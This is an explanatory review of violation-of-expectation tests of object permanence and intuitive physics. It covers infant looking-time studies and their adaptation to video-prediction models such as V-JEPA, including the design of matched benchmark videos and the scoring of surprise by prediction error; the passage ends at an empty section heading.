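# Violation-of-expectation tests of object permanence and intuitive physics in AI models

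## What the test is and where it comes from

A violation-of-expectation test compares the response to a possible event with the response to a closely matched impossible one. Developmental psychologists developed the method in the 1980s to learn what babies, who cannot yet talk or do much with their hands, expect of physical objects. Since 2018, researchers have given tests of the same design to AI models that learn from video. Both fields use the tests to study intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects behave that lets a person catch a ball without calculating its path. Much of the work concerns one part of intuitive physics, object permanence, which is the principle that objects continue to exist when out of sight and do not appear or vanish.

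A psychologist can test whether a baby notices something wrong when an object vanishes by showing the baby two events. In the first, a toy train rolls behind a screen and stops there, but when the screen is lifted, the train is gone. In the second, which is physically possible, the train rolls on past the screen and out of view before the screen is lifted. Both events end with the same empty stage, so the final scene alone cannot explain a stronger response to the first.

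Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded*, ran nearly this test with animated toys. A toy either stopped in an open doorway or kept moving until it was out of sight. The door then closed for two seconds and reopened to show either the toy or an empty doorway. They measured pupil size because pupils widen with mental effort. Nineteen 18-month-olds had larger pupils when the doorway was empty but should have contained the toy. Ten-month-olds showed no such difference, and neither group reacted when a toy appeared in a doorway that should have been empty.

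To test a video model, the researcher feeds it the same clips and has it predict the coming frames at each step. The researcher then computes the prediction error, which is the distance between the prediction and what actually appears. The model passes on this pair of clips if the error is larger for the train that vanished than for the train that left.

### From searching to looking

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested object permanence by covering an attractive toy with a cloth while an infant watched. Infants younger than about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could grasp both cloths and toys. Piaget concluded that, for these infants, the toy stopped existing when it was hidden and began to exist again when it reappeared.

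The task requires more than a belief about the toy, however. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) points out that the infant has to remove the cloth in order to take the toy, and Piaget's own observations of motor development also put the start of such two-step sequences at about nine months. A younger baby might know where the toy is but be unable to organise the retrieval. Piaget did know of earlier hints of permanence. Babies of about four months look ahead along the path of a moving object they have lost sight of, but he interpreted this as the baby continuing an action already under way. A convincing test therefore needed a response that could not be the continuation of an earlier action.

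Looking time seemed a suitable measure. The baby sits on a parent's lap facing a small stage, and the parent wears blacked-out glasses or keeps their eyes shut. Two observers watch the baby through peepholes, without seeing the stage or knowing the order of events, and hold down a button for as long as the baby looks at the stage. In the first phase, familiarisation, the experimenter repeats one event until the baby's interest drops. In the stricter form, habituation, this phase normally runs until looking time over three successive trials has fallen to half of what it was over the first three. The baby then sees a possible and an impossible event in alternation, and each trial lasts until the baby looks away for two seconds. The researcher averages the looking times over all the babies and compares the two events, on the assumption, common in infant research, that babies look longer at what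 they find new or surprising.

### The rotating screen and the hidden shelf

Baillargeon and colleagues tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and twelve days. A wooden screen lay flat on the stage and swung up and over like a drawbridge, through 180 degrees, then back again. Once the infants had tired of this, the experimenters stood a bright yellow box behind the screen, so that the rising screen hid it. In the possible event the screen travelled 120 degrees, met the box and came back. In the impossible event it carried on through the full 180 degrees, straight across the place where the box stood, and uncovered the box intact on its return. (A one-way mirror and a change of lighting switched the infant's view, mid-swing, to a second stage with no box.)

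The impossible event repeats the movement the infants had already grown bored of, whereas the possible event shows a new, shorter one. A baby for whom the hidden box no longer exists should therefore look longer at the possible event. The infants instead looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials, and a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in ten thousand. Because babies might simply prefer larger swings, a control experiment tested 22 other infants with the box to one side, out of the screen's way. They showed no overall preference. Those who saw the 180-degree swing first did look longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials.

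Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, took the method down to younger babies. A platform now lowered the box out of the way, the possible swing stopped at 112 degrees, and the control group saw no box at all, since a box off to the side might have held their eyes. The mean looking times, in seconds, were these:

| Infants | Full 180° swing | Shorter swing |
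|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind screen | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, box, fast habituators | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, box, slow habituators | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, toy figure, fast habituators | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, toy figure, slow habituators | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The result at four and a half months is fairly clear on average, but each group had only 12 infants and individual looking times varied widely (the standard deviation for the impossible event was 20.6 seconds). At three and a half months, the group as a whole showed no reliable difference. The effect appeared only when Baillargeon separated the infants who had habituated within six or seven trials from those who took longer or never did. Splitting a null result after seeing the data can easily produce false patterns, so the repeat experiment in the last two rows is important. It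 used 24 new infants and a Mr. Potato Head in place of the box, and found the same split. About half of the youngest babies still showed no sign of the expectation. Baillargeon suggests that they may have been tired or inattentive, or may have been slower to form it. Others dispute the interpretation even for the babies who did look longer. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, attribute looking times in this design to preferences for novel and familiar displays.

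In 1992 Elizabeth Spelke and three co-workers published experiments with a different arrangement, in which the critical motion is hidden and the infant sees only where the object ends up. *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) describes the version with a falling object. Four-month-olds first watched the object drop to the floor of a stage. The experimenter then added a solid shelf above the floor, placed a screen in front, and dropped the object behind it. The experimenter removed the screen to show the object either on the shelf, which should have stopped it, or on the floor below. Infants looked longer when the object was on the floor, even though they had already seen it land there during familiarisation.

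Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) add in *Early knowledge of object motion* that a control group saw the same final displays after events in which nothing impossible had happened, which ruled out a simple preference for one display. Infants of two and a half months responded in the same way to a ball that rolled behind a screen and turned up on the far side of a barrier. But infants did not react to everything an adult finds odd. Four-month-olds looked no longer at a falling object that had apparently stopped in mid-air than at one resting on a surface.

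Not every study has reproduced the solidity finding. In two experiments with 47 four-month-olds, Bremner and colleagues rolled a ball behind an occluder with an obstruction in its path. The infants did not look longer when the ball appeared beyond the obstruction. Hood and colleagues turned the shelf experiment into a search task for two-year-olds. The children watched a ball drop to the stage floor three times. The experimenters then added a shelf, with one cup on it and another below, and dropped the ball again behind a screen. Only 12 of 30 children reached for the upper cup, where the ball had to be, compared with 25 of 30 others who had watched no falling balls and could only guess. At two and a half, 14 of 15 children chose correctly. Most two-year-olds therefore failed a search version of a problem that four-month-olds appear to solve in looking-time tests. Search tasks may well fail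 to reveal knowledge that children have, but looking times may also reflect a kind of knowledge that babies cannot use.

### Permanence, continuity and solidity

The train that is gone when the screen lifts violates object permanence. Continuity is the principle that objects move along connected paths and do not jump from place to place. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes a violation of continuity in which three-month-olds watched a toy mouse run back and forth behind a wide screen. The experimenters then cut a window in the middle of the screen, low enough that the mouse should have been visible as it passed, but it never appeared. The infants looked longer at this than at a version with the window above the top of the mouse. The object lying under the shelf violates solidity, the principle that two solid objects cannot occupy the same place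 or pass through each other.

These principles overlap. Spelke's *Initial knowledge* (1994) uses a single principle of continuity, which says that objects move on "connected, unobstructed paths". Solidity is the "unobstructed" part of that principle. Tests of AI models tend to list the principles separately. IntPhys 2, a set of synthetic test videos released in 2025, covers object permanence, continuous motion, solidity and constancy of an object's properties, according to the summary in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026).

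Occlusion hides the part of the event that would show which principle has failed. The mouse that fails to appear in the window may have jumped across the gap, which breaks continuity, or it may have stopped existing on one side and come back on the other, which breaks permanence. A ball that comes to rest beyond a hidden wall has either gone through the wall, which breaks solidity, or reached the far side without crossing the space between, which breaks continuity. The rotating screen tests two principles at once, because a baby will find the full swing odd only if it expects both that the box is still there and that the screen cannot pass through it. Longer looking is therefore evidence for both expectations, but equal looking would not show which was missing. The same ambiguity applies to a model's result on a video labelled "solidity".

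### Prediction error in place of looking time

A computer stores a video as a series of still frames, each a grid of pixels whose colours are recorded as numbers. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns one set of numbers into another, and the result depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train a network to predict video, engineers withhold part of a clip, such as the last few frames, and have the network predict it from the rest. They measure how far the prediction is from the withheld part and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over a huge collection of clips. The engineers don't define objects for the network, and it learns regularities because they improve its predictions.

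In pixel prediction, the model predicts a colour value for every pixel of the missing frames, so a person can view the prediction as a picture. But much of a frame, such as the flicker of leaves or the grain of a carpet, is unpredictable and unimportant, and it still counts towards the error. Uncertainty also causes blur. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a faint ball in both places, which matches neither outcome.

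In representation prediction, a model predicts a representation of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels. A representation is the list of numbers into which a network turns an image or a video, and a well-trained network should produce similar lists for two views of the same toy in slightly different light. V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, works this way. Its encoder turns the visible part of a clip into a representation, and its predictor uses it to predict the representation of the missing part. Training then reduces the distance between this prediction and the representation that an encoder gives to the missing part itself. The network could reduce this distance to zero without learning anything useful by giving every video the same representation. To guard against this, V-JEPA takes the target from a separate, slowly updated copy of the encoder.

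Either way, the prediction error at time t has the same form:

e(t) = d(ŷ(t), y(t))

Here ŷ(t) is the prediction, y(t) is what the network then receives, as pixels or as a representation, and d is a measure of distance, such as the average absolute difference between their corresponding values. If y is an encoder's representation and contains little information about a small toy, the toy can vanish with hardly any effect on the error.

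Researchers took prediction error as the counterpart of looking time for fairly clear reasons. Babies look and predictive networks predict without instructions, so neither measure requires language or training in the task. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) cites an evaluation in which V-JEPA's error distinguished several types of plausible and implausible event, although nobody had trained it to do so. Psychologists also explained long looking as a response to an outcome that departed from what the baby expected, and prediction error measures such a departure directly. The comparison also bears on Spelke's argument that continuity is innate, which rests partly on the claim that experience offers poor evidence for it, since objects enter and leave view with every eye movement. If a network that started from random weights learned continuity by watching enough video, that would count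 against this part of her reasoning, at least as a claim about what can be learned.

The analogy is weakest in how the two numbers are produced. Looking time is a behaviour, and several things can lengthen it. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, list a violated physical expectation, plain visual novelty, and curiosity about what caused the surprise, and note that more than one could act at once. Six-month-olds tested by Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, looked longer when an object had been secretly swapped for another, but also when the object was merely new. Babies also get bored and fussy, as the slow habituators did.

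The experimenter sets up the calculation that produces a network's error, deciding how many frames the model receives, how far ahead it predicts, which distance measure to use and how to combine the results into one surprise score. In one demonstration, *IntPhys 2* (2025) gave a V-JEPA model up to 20 frames of context, taking every tenth frame of the video, and had it predict the next two. Other context and prediction lengths did not change the model's behaviour in that scene. But the error also varied considerably when nothing impossible was happening. It fell while only the screen was moving and rose when a ball rolled into view and picked up speed.

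## Making matched possible and impossible videos

A textured floor, a bright object or a fast-moving screen could raise a model's error when nothing impossible is happening, just as a ball rolling into view can. Researchers rarely know in advance which of these will affect a given model, so a high surprise score for an impossible video proves little by itself. They usually address this by building the possible and impossible videos from the same parts, so that a feature that raises the error in one raises it equally in the other.

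### The IntPhys videos

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) applied this idea in *IntPhys*, a public set of test videos that they revised in 2019. They made the videos with Unreal Engine, software for building video games, which let them remove an object without changing the rest of the scene. The test has three blocks, which cover object permanence, shape constancy (a rigid object keeps its shape) and continuity, but none for solidity.

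In a simple set of object permanence videos, a screen rises until it completely covers a spot on the floor where an object may be standing, stays up for a varying time and comes down again. In the two possible videos, the object is either present both before and after the screen is up or absent both times. In the two impossible ones, it vanishes behind the screen or appears from nowhere. Riochet and colleagues make all four by joining each of two beginnings to each of two endings, so the possible pair contains exactly the same frames as the impossible pair, combined differently.

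Each block has 18 kinds of scene. The impossible change happens in plain view or behind a screen, and the scene contains one, two or three objects. The objects stand still, move with one impossible change, or move with two, in which case the second change reverses the first, as in 0-1-0 or 1-0-1. The final test has 200 renderings of each kind of scene, or 3,600 videos per block, with shapes, textures, distances, paths and camera position varied at random. A smaller development set, with 20 renderings of each kind, lets researchers choose a scoring method before they submit results on the full test.

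The training set contains 15,000 short videos, about 21 hours in all, all showing possible events. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) explains that a model trained on impossible videos might learn to recognise them by some statistical feature unrelated to physics. Riochet and colleagues also supply the outline of each object in every frame, but they shuffle the labels between frames, so the model has to work out which outlines belong to the same object.

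### What cancels out

Suppose that a model's surprise score is a sum of values, one for each frame, and that each value depends on that frame alone. The value might reflect brightness, clutter, or how unusual the object looks. Let a₁ be the total for the opening frames with the object and a₀ the total without it. Let b₁ and b₀ be the corresponding totals for the closing frames, and m the total for the frames in which the screen hides everything. The two kinds of video then add up as follows:

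Possible: (a₁ + m + b₁) + (a₀ + m + b₀)

Impossible: (a₁ + m + b₀) + (a₀ + m + b₁)

Both sums equal a₁ + a₀ + b₁ + b₀ + 2m, whatever the individual values are. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a model that has a higher error whenever an object is in the picture:

| Video | Before | Screen up | After | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1, possible | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 0-0, possible | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
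| 1-0, impossible | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 0-1, impossible | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The possible videos' scores total 21, and so do the impossible ones'. Pairwise accuracy is also at chance. Among videos that begin the same way, 1-0 scores lower than 1-1, which is wrong, and 0-1 scores higher than 0-0, which is right. The relative surprise is b₀ − b₁ in one pair and b₁ − b₀ in the other, so any such score gets exactly one of the two pairs right unless the values tie. A set therefore needs both appearances and disappearances. With disappearances alone, a model could score 100% just by having a higher error on empty scenes.

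The proof depends on summing each video's frame values. If the researcher scores each video by its highest value instead, the possible videos get 6 and 3 and the impossible ones get 5 and 6. The impossible videos then have the higher total, 11 against 9, although the model still treats every frame in isolation. Comparing the videos pair by pair removes this advantage, since 1-0 (5) again scores below 1-1 (6), and accuracy returns to 50%.

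### What does not cancel out

A score that compares frames with one another can avoid the cancellation. One such score subtracts the last picture before the screen goes up from the first picture after it comes down, and uses the size of the difference as the surprise score. If the object stands still, the difference is zero for the possible videos (1-1 and 0-0) and large for the impossible ones (1-0 and 0-1), so this rule passes every such item. It needs only a stored picture and a subtraction, and it doesn't represent an object that continues to exist behind the screen.

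The more complicated IntPhys scenes make this shortcut harder to use. When objects move, the picture changes in the possible videos too, so simple subtraction no longer separates them cleanly from the impossible ones. When a second change reverses the first, the first and last pictures show the same number of objects in both possible and impossible videos. A program could still count patches of colour at every stage and react to any change in the count. To prevent this, the test must include events in which an object has a legitimate reason to be gone. The toy train rolling out of view is one such event, because whether the empty stage is possible depends only on what happens between the first and last pictures.

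### Changes in view and behind a screen

When an object vanishes in plain view, a whole patch of pixels changes suddenly from one frame to the next. This is unusual in natural video, where neighbouring frames are nearly the same. A model could therefore have a high error at that point because it has learned that pixels change gradually. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* raises this objection to tests of teleportation, which also show motion that is statistically unusual.

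A change behind a screen leaves no such jump, because the frames on either side of the cut show the raised screen and are the same in all four videos. The cancellation argument then extends from single frames to short stretches of video. Suppose the value at each moment depends on a stretch of consecutive frames, and the screen hides everything for at least as long as that stretch. No stretch can include frames from both before and after everything was hidden, so every stretch in the impossible videos also occurs in the possible ones, and the sums are again equal. A model scored by adding up its errors can therefore beat chance only if it carries information across the time when the object is out of sight. This makes the occluded videos the stronger test of object permanence, though the stored picture described above would also carry enough information for the simplest of them.

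Riochet and colleagues first tried to predict pixels, but this failed to produce convincing motion, especially for small objects on detailed backgrounds. They therefore trained one network to label each part of the image as background, screen or object, and a second to predict these labels, called a mask, for a future frame. The second network took two frames as input and predicted the mask either 5 or 35 frames ahead (about 0.3 or 2.3 seconds at 15 frames a second). They scored each video's plausibility by its least plausible frame.

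Riochet and colleagues report a relative error rate, the share of matched sets in which the impossible videos have a higher total plausibility score than the possible ones. Chance is 50%. The table gives this rate for their main network. It also gives error rates for human adults, which they calculated from ratings of single videos.

| Block | Network, 5 frames ahead: visible / occluded | Network, 35 frames ahead: visible / occluded | Adults: visible / occluded |
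|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 9% / 49% | 7% / 52% | 18% / 30% |
| Shape constancy | 16% / 49% | 11% / 52% | 22% / 30% |
| Continuity | 28% / 49% | 32% / 51% | 28% / 47% |

The network did well on many visible changes but was at chance on occluded ones in every block. A second type of network, trained against another that learned to tell its predictions from real masks, showed the same pattern. Its errors for permanence at the shorter range were 15% on visible changes and 48% on occluded ones. The main network made almost no errors in any block when objects stood still in plain view. Its errors rose when objects moved and generally rose with the number of objects. This roughly fits what we would expect if the network was reacting to abrupt changes, which stand out most when nothing else is moving.

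Riochet and colleagues attribute the failure on occluded videos to memory, since objects usually stay behind the screen for longer than the 5 frames the networks predict ahead. They also write that the networks predicting 35 frames ahead did better on these videos, as expected, but their figures do not support this. The main network's error on occluded permanence rose from 49% to 52% and the other network's stayed at 48%, so predicting further ahead was apparently not enough.

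The cancellation argument also does not fully apply to these results, because the scoring method takes the worst frame of each video and then compares totals for the set. This could have helped a network that had learned nothing about permanence, but the chance-level results on occluded videos suggest that it did not help much here.

For the human comparison, 540 people recruited online each rated 40 videos from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). Riochet and colleagues told them that some videos showed impossible events, without saying what kind. The error rates on visible permanence, 9% for the network and 18% for the adults, are not comparable, because the network had the advantage of being scored within matched sets. When Riochet and colleagues ranked all the videos together, the network's error rose to 33%, because it could rate a possible but crowded scene as less plausible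 than an impossible but simple one.

People also made many errors. They misjudged 13% of the easiest permanence scenes, with a single motionless object in plain view, so some of the errors probably reflect inattention (the task paid one dollar and took about seven minutes). But the 47% error on occluded continuity is too high for inattention to explain. For moving objects in those scenes, the error was 51% or 52%, so adults could not tell when an object's hidden path had been impossible, and a model that fails on these videos does no worse than they did. The paper's table and explanation place this near-chance result with occluded objects, although one sentence attributes it to visible ones.

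### Crossing the obstacle with the outcome

A solidity test needs a different kind of matching. Suppose a ball falls towards a solid platform and either stops there or passes through. A model may have higher error for falling balls in general, perhaps because they move further across the picture. It would then score 100% on this pair without any sensitivity to the platform.

The remedy is to add a second setting, in which the platform has an opening under the ball. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* uses this design in 256 configurations:

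| | Ball stops at platform height | Ball falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Opening | impossible | possible |

Suppose a model's error is the sum of one amount that depends on the setting and another that depends on the ball's path. If falling adds two units more than stopping, it does so in both settings, so the model is right about the platform and wrong about the opening, and its pairwise accuracy is exactly 50%. If stopping adds more error than falling, the model is wrong about the platform and right about the opening, and its accuracy is again 50%. The V-JEPA 2 model in that work followed this second pattern, with a higher mean error for stopping in both settings. To score above 50% across the whole set, a model's error has to depend on the combination of obstacle and outcome.

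A researcher can be even stricter and count a set as passed only if the model gets both settings right. A model that always prefers the same path then scores 0%, and one that guesses randomly scores 25%.

The before-and-after subtraction that solves the simplest permanence sets does not help here, because the ball changes position in all four videos and neither final position is always impossible. But the videos are less exactly matched than in IntPhys. Platforms with and without an opening look different, and the shadows and the visible part of the ball also differ. The safest comparison is therefore between the two outcomes within each setting, because those videos share their opening frames and the model makes the same prediction for both.

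### Filming real events

Simulation gives the researcher control over every pixel, but the scenes look artificial. *LikePhys* (2025), a test for video generators, uses simulation on the grounds that matched pairs are infeasible to obtain from real footage, because real objects always obey the laws of physics. Researchers who study infants have worked around that problem for decades by staging seemingly impossible events with trapdoors, mirrors and other tricks. Weihs, Yuile and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI*, used the same approach for a test called InfLevel. Part of the test consists of videos filmed in an infant laboratory, and another part comes from a simulator.

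InfLevel covers three principles. In the "continuity" videos, an object may appear or disappear under a cover. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) renames this category "object permanence", since that is the principle being violated. In the solidity videos, a person lowers a cover over an object and slides the cover aside. The object should move with the cover, but in the impossible version it stays behind, as if it had passed through the cover's back wall. In the gravity videos, a person drops an object into a cup that is either intact or has had its bottom cut out, and the object either stays in the cup or falls through.

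The gravity videos pair each type of cup with each outcome, just as the platform test pairs each obstacle condition with each path. But the viewer cannot see whether the cup has a bottom while the object is dropping, so the person has to show the cup to the camera first. The solidity videos need a similar introduction. Garrido and colleagues point out that the task is impossible without this introduction, and that it requires more memory than the models they tested have. The V-JEPA models in their study, for example, take in clips of at most three seconds. A model that no longer has access to the introduction when the object drops will perform at chance, whatever it has learned about gravity.

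Filmed videos also cannot match pixel for pixel. According to Garrido and colleagues, the videos in an InfLevel pair differ visually only in their lighting. But the terms in the cancellation argument no longer cancel exactly, because the same beginning has slightly different values in two separate takes. These differences should roughly average out over many pairs if the lighting varies at random, but not if the impossible videos tend to be a little darker.

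Weihs and colleagues tested ten network architectures for video understanding in 60 experiments. The models performed at or near chance on all three principles, whatever their training and whatever the measure. Weihs and Kembhavi add in *Is AI smarter than an infant?* that some models frequently gave the impossible event the lower surprise score. The result is most informative for permanence, where no introductory event is necessary and a lack of long memory is a less likely explanation for failure. These findings apply to systems from 2022, and Garrido and colleagues have since found a model that scores well above chance on the same permanence videos.

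AI2, a Seattle research institute, forbids any training on the videos on their download page. It warns that even a probe trained on them could pass by extracting and matching visual features, so the score would reflect what a model can learn from the test instead of its existing knowledge. The strict control that makes the videos useful also makes them easy to solve with a purpose-built rule. Adults scored close to 100% in AI2's exploratory experiments. AI2 therefore treats a low score as clear evidence of failure, but advises checking how a high-scoring model was trained and what its designers built into it.

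### Five categories of event

*A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues, 2021) is based on a broader range of infant experiments. Its 25,000 pairs of simulated videos are split equally among support, occlusion, containment, collision and barrier events. Several categories vary the conditions that decide the outcome. For example, a barrier may be solid, be soft or have an opening, and an object may be too tall for its container or short enough to disappear inside it.

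Fifty adults rated a sample of the videos, and each saw only one video from any pair. Impossible videos received the higher rating in 83% of comparisons on average, ranging from 95% for containment to 69% for support, where the camera angle made it hard to judge whether an object would balance. A network that first estimated properties such as height and then applied learned rules reached 75%, or 70% without the rules. Besides the videos, the network trained on labels for the properties and rules, and the researchers gave it the true outcome of each event to compare with its prediction.

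Their simple baseline scored exactly 50% in every category. They trained it to output a surprise score directly, using only possible videos, for which the correct score was always zero, so it learned to output zero for everything. Every pair was therefore a tie, which the scoring rule counted as half a success. A researcher should report the number of ties as well as the average, because the average alone would not distinguish this network from one that guessed. Training on possible videos suits models that predict frames, because they have something to learn from every video. A network that only has to label the videos can give the same answer each time, as this one did.

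### Design choices and the faults they prevent

Some faults come from the video files rather than the events they show. Ordinary video compression stores many frames as changes from earlier ones, so a frame after the cut may carry faint traces of the frames before it, making two endings that should match differ. IntPhys avoids this by storing every frame as a separate image. Researchers can also make mistakes when assembling the pairs. *PhysTrace* (2026) excludes seven of the 506 pairs in IntPhys 2 because their possible and impossible videos were identical.

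The following table lists precautions for building a new set of videos. For each one, the last column gives the result that would be misleading without that precaution.

| Design choice | Misleading result without it |
|---|---|
| Join the same beginnings to the same endings | A brighter or busier picture passes for a violation |
| Include appearances as well as disappearances | A model with higher error on empty scenes scores 100% |
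| Make the change behind a screen, for longer than the model's span | A jump between neighbouring frames gives the change away |
| Use moving objects, reversed changes and legitimate exits | A comparison of two stored pictures is enough |
| Cross the obstacle with the outcome | A preference for one path looks like a grasp of solidity |
| Keep impossible videos out of training | The model learns a visual mark of the impossible videos |
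| Vary objects, camera and timing at random | The model relies on one place or moment in the video |
| Store frames without compression | Traces of earlier frames reveal which ending is false |
| Check for identical files and report ties | A faulty pair or a constant score looks like guessing |

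## Turning a model's predictions into a surprise score

A model can predict what comes next at many points in a video, so a test yields a series of errors for each video. To decide whether the model has passed, the researcher has to reduce each series to a single number and compare the numbers. Garrido and colleagues used a procedure for this that *IntPhys 2* later adapted.

### From windows to one number

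Garrido and colleagues ran V-JEPA on the IntPhys videos in the following steps, without changing any of its weights:

1. Keep every second frame, which leaves 7.5 frames for each second of video.
2. Take a window of 16 consecutive frames. The first C frames are the context and the remaining M are the future.
3. Pass the context frames through the encoder.
4. Have the predictor use the result to predict the representation of the M future frames.
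5. Pass the whole window through the slowly updated copy of the encoder, and keep only the part that belongs to the future frames.
6. Take the absolute difference between each predicted value and its observed counterpart, and average these differences. The result is the window's prediction error.
7. Move the window forward by two frames and repeat until the end of the video.
8. Combine the errors from all the windows into a surprise score by taking their mean or their maximum.

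*Probing Where Surprise Happens* uses the same windows and notes that an IntPhys video has 100 frames. The first step therefore leaves 50, and the window takes 17 positions. In symbols, the error for the window that starts at frame t is:

e(t) = (1/K) Σ |ŷₖ(t) − yₖ(t)|

Here ŷ(t) = p(f(context)), where f is the encoder and p the predictor. The observed values y(t) are the future part of g(window), where g is the slowly updated encoder. K is the number of values in the representation of the future frames, and the sum runs over all of them. The two surprise scores are:

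S_mean = (1/W) Σ e(t)

S_max = the largest e(t)

W is the number of windows. Garrido and colleagues write a plain sum in the first formula, and in the second they divide by the number of frames instead of windows. Neither choice affects which of two equally long videos scores higher. Averaging matters when comparing different values of C, because a longer context leaves fewer frames to predict, which makes a plain sum smaller.

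The same formulas work for pixel prediction. For VideoMAEv2, a model that fills in missing pixels, g returns the observed pixels, rescaled within each small patch of the picture.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the encoder processes the whole window before the researcher picks out the context, information about the future can reach the predictor. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* acknowledges this limitation in one of its experiments.

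### Scoring pairs and single videos

The simplest comparison is a subtraction within each pair, which gives the relative surprise of pair i:

Rᵢ = S(impossible video i) − S(possible video i)

Pairwise accuracy is the share of the N pairs in which this difference is positive:

Pairwise accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Rᵢ > 0]

The term 1[Rᵢ > 0] equals 1 if the difference is positive and 0 otherwise. *X-VoE* (2023), another test built on matched videos, defines accuracy this way, so a tie counts as a mistake.

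Pairwise accuracy ignores how much the surprise scores of the two videos differ. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, plotted V-JEPA's errors over time for matched possible and impossible videos from IntPhys 2. The curves were so similar that the researchers judged accuracy based on the average error to be highly sensitive to noise. It is therefore useful to report the mean and spread of the relative surprise as well.

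Single-video accuracy is a harder measure because the model's score for a video must be informative without the partner's score. The researcher can set a threshold and classify every video that scores above it as impossible. An alternative is to compare every impossible video with every possible one, whatever scenes they show, and calculate the share of comparisons in which the impossible one scores higher. Sixty videos of each kind give 3,600 comparisons. This share is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Garrido and colleagues subtract from 100% to get their single-video error rate. The AUROC measures how well the scores rank the videos, but classifying a new video still requires a threshold.

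### A worked example

Using the mean score, Garrido and colleagues found an average relative surprise of 0.0078 (standard deviation 0.0063) on the 60 object permanence pairs in the IntPhys development set. The possible videos scored 0.560 on average, so the impossible event raised the score by only about 1.4%.

If the 60 differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.0078 and a standard deviation of 0.0063, zero lies 1.24 standard deviations below the mean. About 89% of the differences would then be positive, so pairwise accuracy would be about 89%, or 53 to 54 pairs out of 60.

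The same scores are much less useful without the pairing. Garrido and colleagues also compared the 60 impossible videos as a group with the 60 possible ones, and obtained a t value (the difference between two means divided by the standard error of that difference) of 3.1. With groups of this size, the means are about 0.57 standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them would classify about 61% of the videos correctly. For the maximum score, t was 8.4, which puts the means 1.53 standard deviations apart, and a halfway threshold would classify about 78% correctly.

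| Surprise score | Comparison | t | Illustrative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Within pairs | 9.7 | 89% |
| Maximum | Within pairs | 7.9 | 85% |
| Mean | Single videos, one threshold | 3.1 | 61% |
| Maximum | Single videos, one threshold | 8.4 | 78% |

The percentages are illustrative, and Garrido and colleagues did not report them. They are based on the assumption of normal distributions and, for single videos, equal spreads in the two groups. Maximum scores varied more for possible videos than for impossible ones, so a better-placed threshold could raise accuracy by a few percentage points.

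The reported pairwise accuracy averaged 98% over the three IntPhys properties, higher than in the illustration, so the differences were probably not normally distributed. A few very large positive differences would increase the standard deviation without making any pair's difference negative.

Pairing helps because it removes most of the variation between scenes. The average gap between impossible and possible videos is 0.0078 in both comparisons, but single videos vary around their group's mean with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Much of this variation presumably comes from features of the scene, such as how many objects it contains and how much they move. Paired videos share these features, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels their effect, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.0063.

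In an invented example, a plain scene gets a surprise score of 0.550 when the event is possible and 0.558 when it is impossible, while a cluttered scene gets 0.575 and 0.583. Within each pair, the impossible video correctly scores higher. But any threshold low enough to flag the impossible video of the plain scene also flags the possible video of the cluttered one.

The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.93 between the surprise scores of the two videos in a pair. If the scores were uncorrelated, the differences within pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.020, and pairwise accuracy would be only about 65%. A model can therefore do very well on pairs even if its surprise score for a single video is a poor indicator of whether the event was possible.

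### Mean or maximum

On the larger private test set, the better score again depended on whether videos were judged in pairs or singly. For object permanence, the mean put 0.28% of pairs in the wrong order and the maximum put 4.4% in the wrong order. For single videos, the error rate was 38.3% with the mean and 19.2% with the maximum.

Garrido and colleagues say the maximum does better on single videos because it removes the contribution of scene complexity. This seems only partly right, because a cluttered scene can raise the error in every window, including the highest. Dilution may matter more, because a violation may affect only a few of the 17 windows. The mean spreads that effect over all of them, while the maximum can keep it at full size. On the development set, the gap between impossible and possible videos was about 0.03 with the maximum, roughly four times the gap with the mean,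 while the spread between videos grew by only about a third.

The maximum has a different weakness when videos are compared in pairs. If the highest error comes from something both videos share, such as an object rolling into view, the maxima may be almost equal even though the violation raised the error elsewhere. This could explain why the maximum got 25.6% of the occluded continuity pairs wrong, compared with 0.19% for the mean.

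Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, used a third rule, checking whether the impossible video had higher surprise than its possible partner in most frames. This prevents one extreme frame from deciding the result, but it can miss a violation that is visible in only a few frames.

### Frame rate, window size and context length

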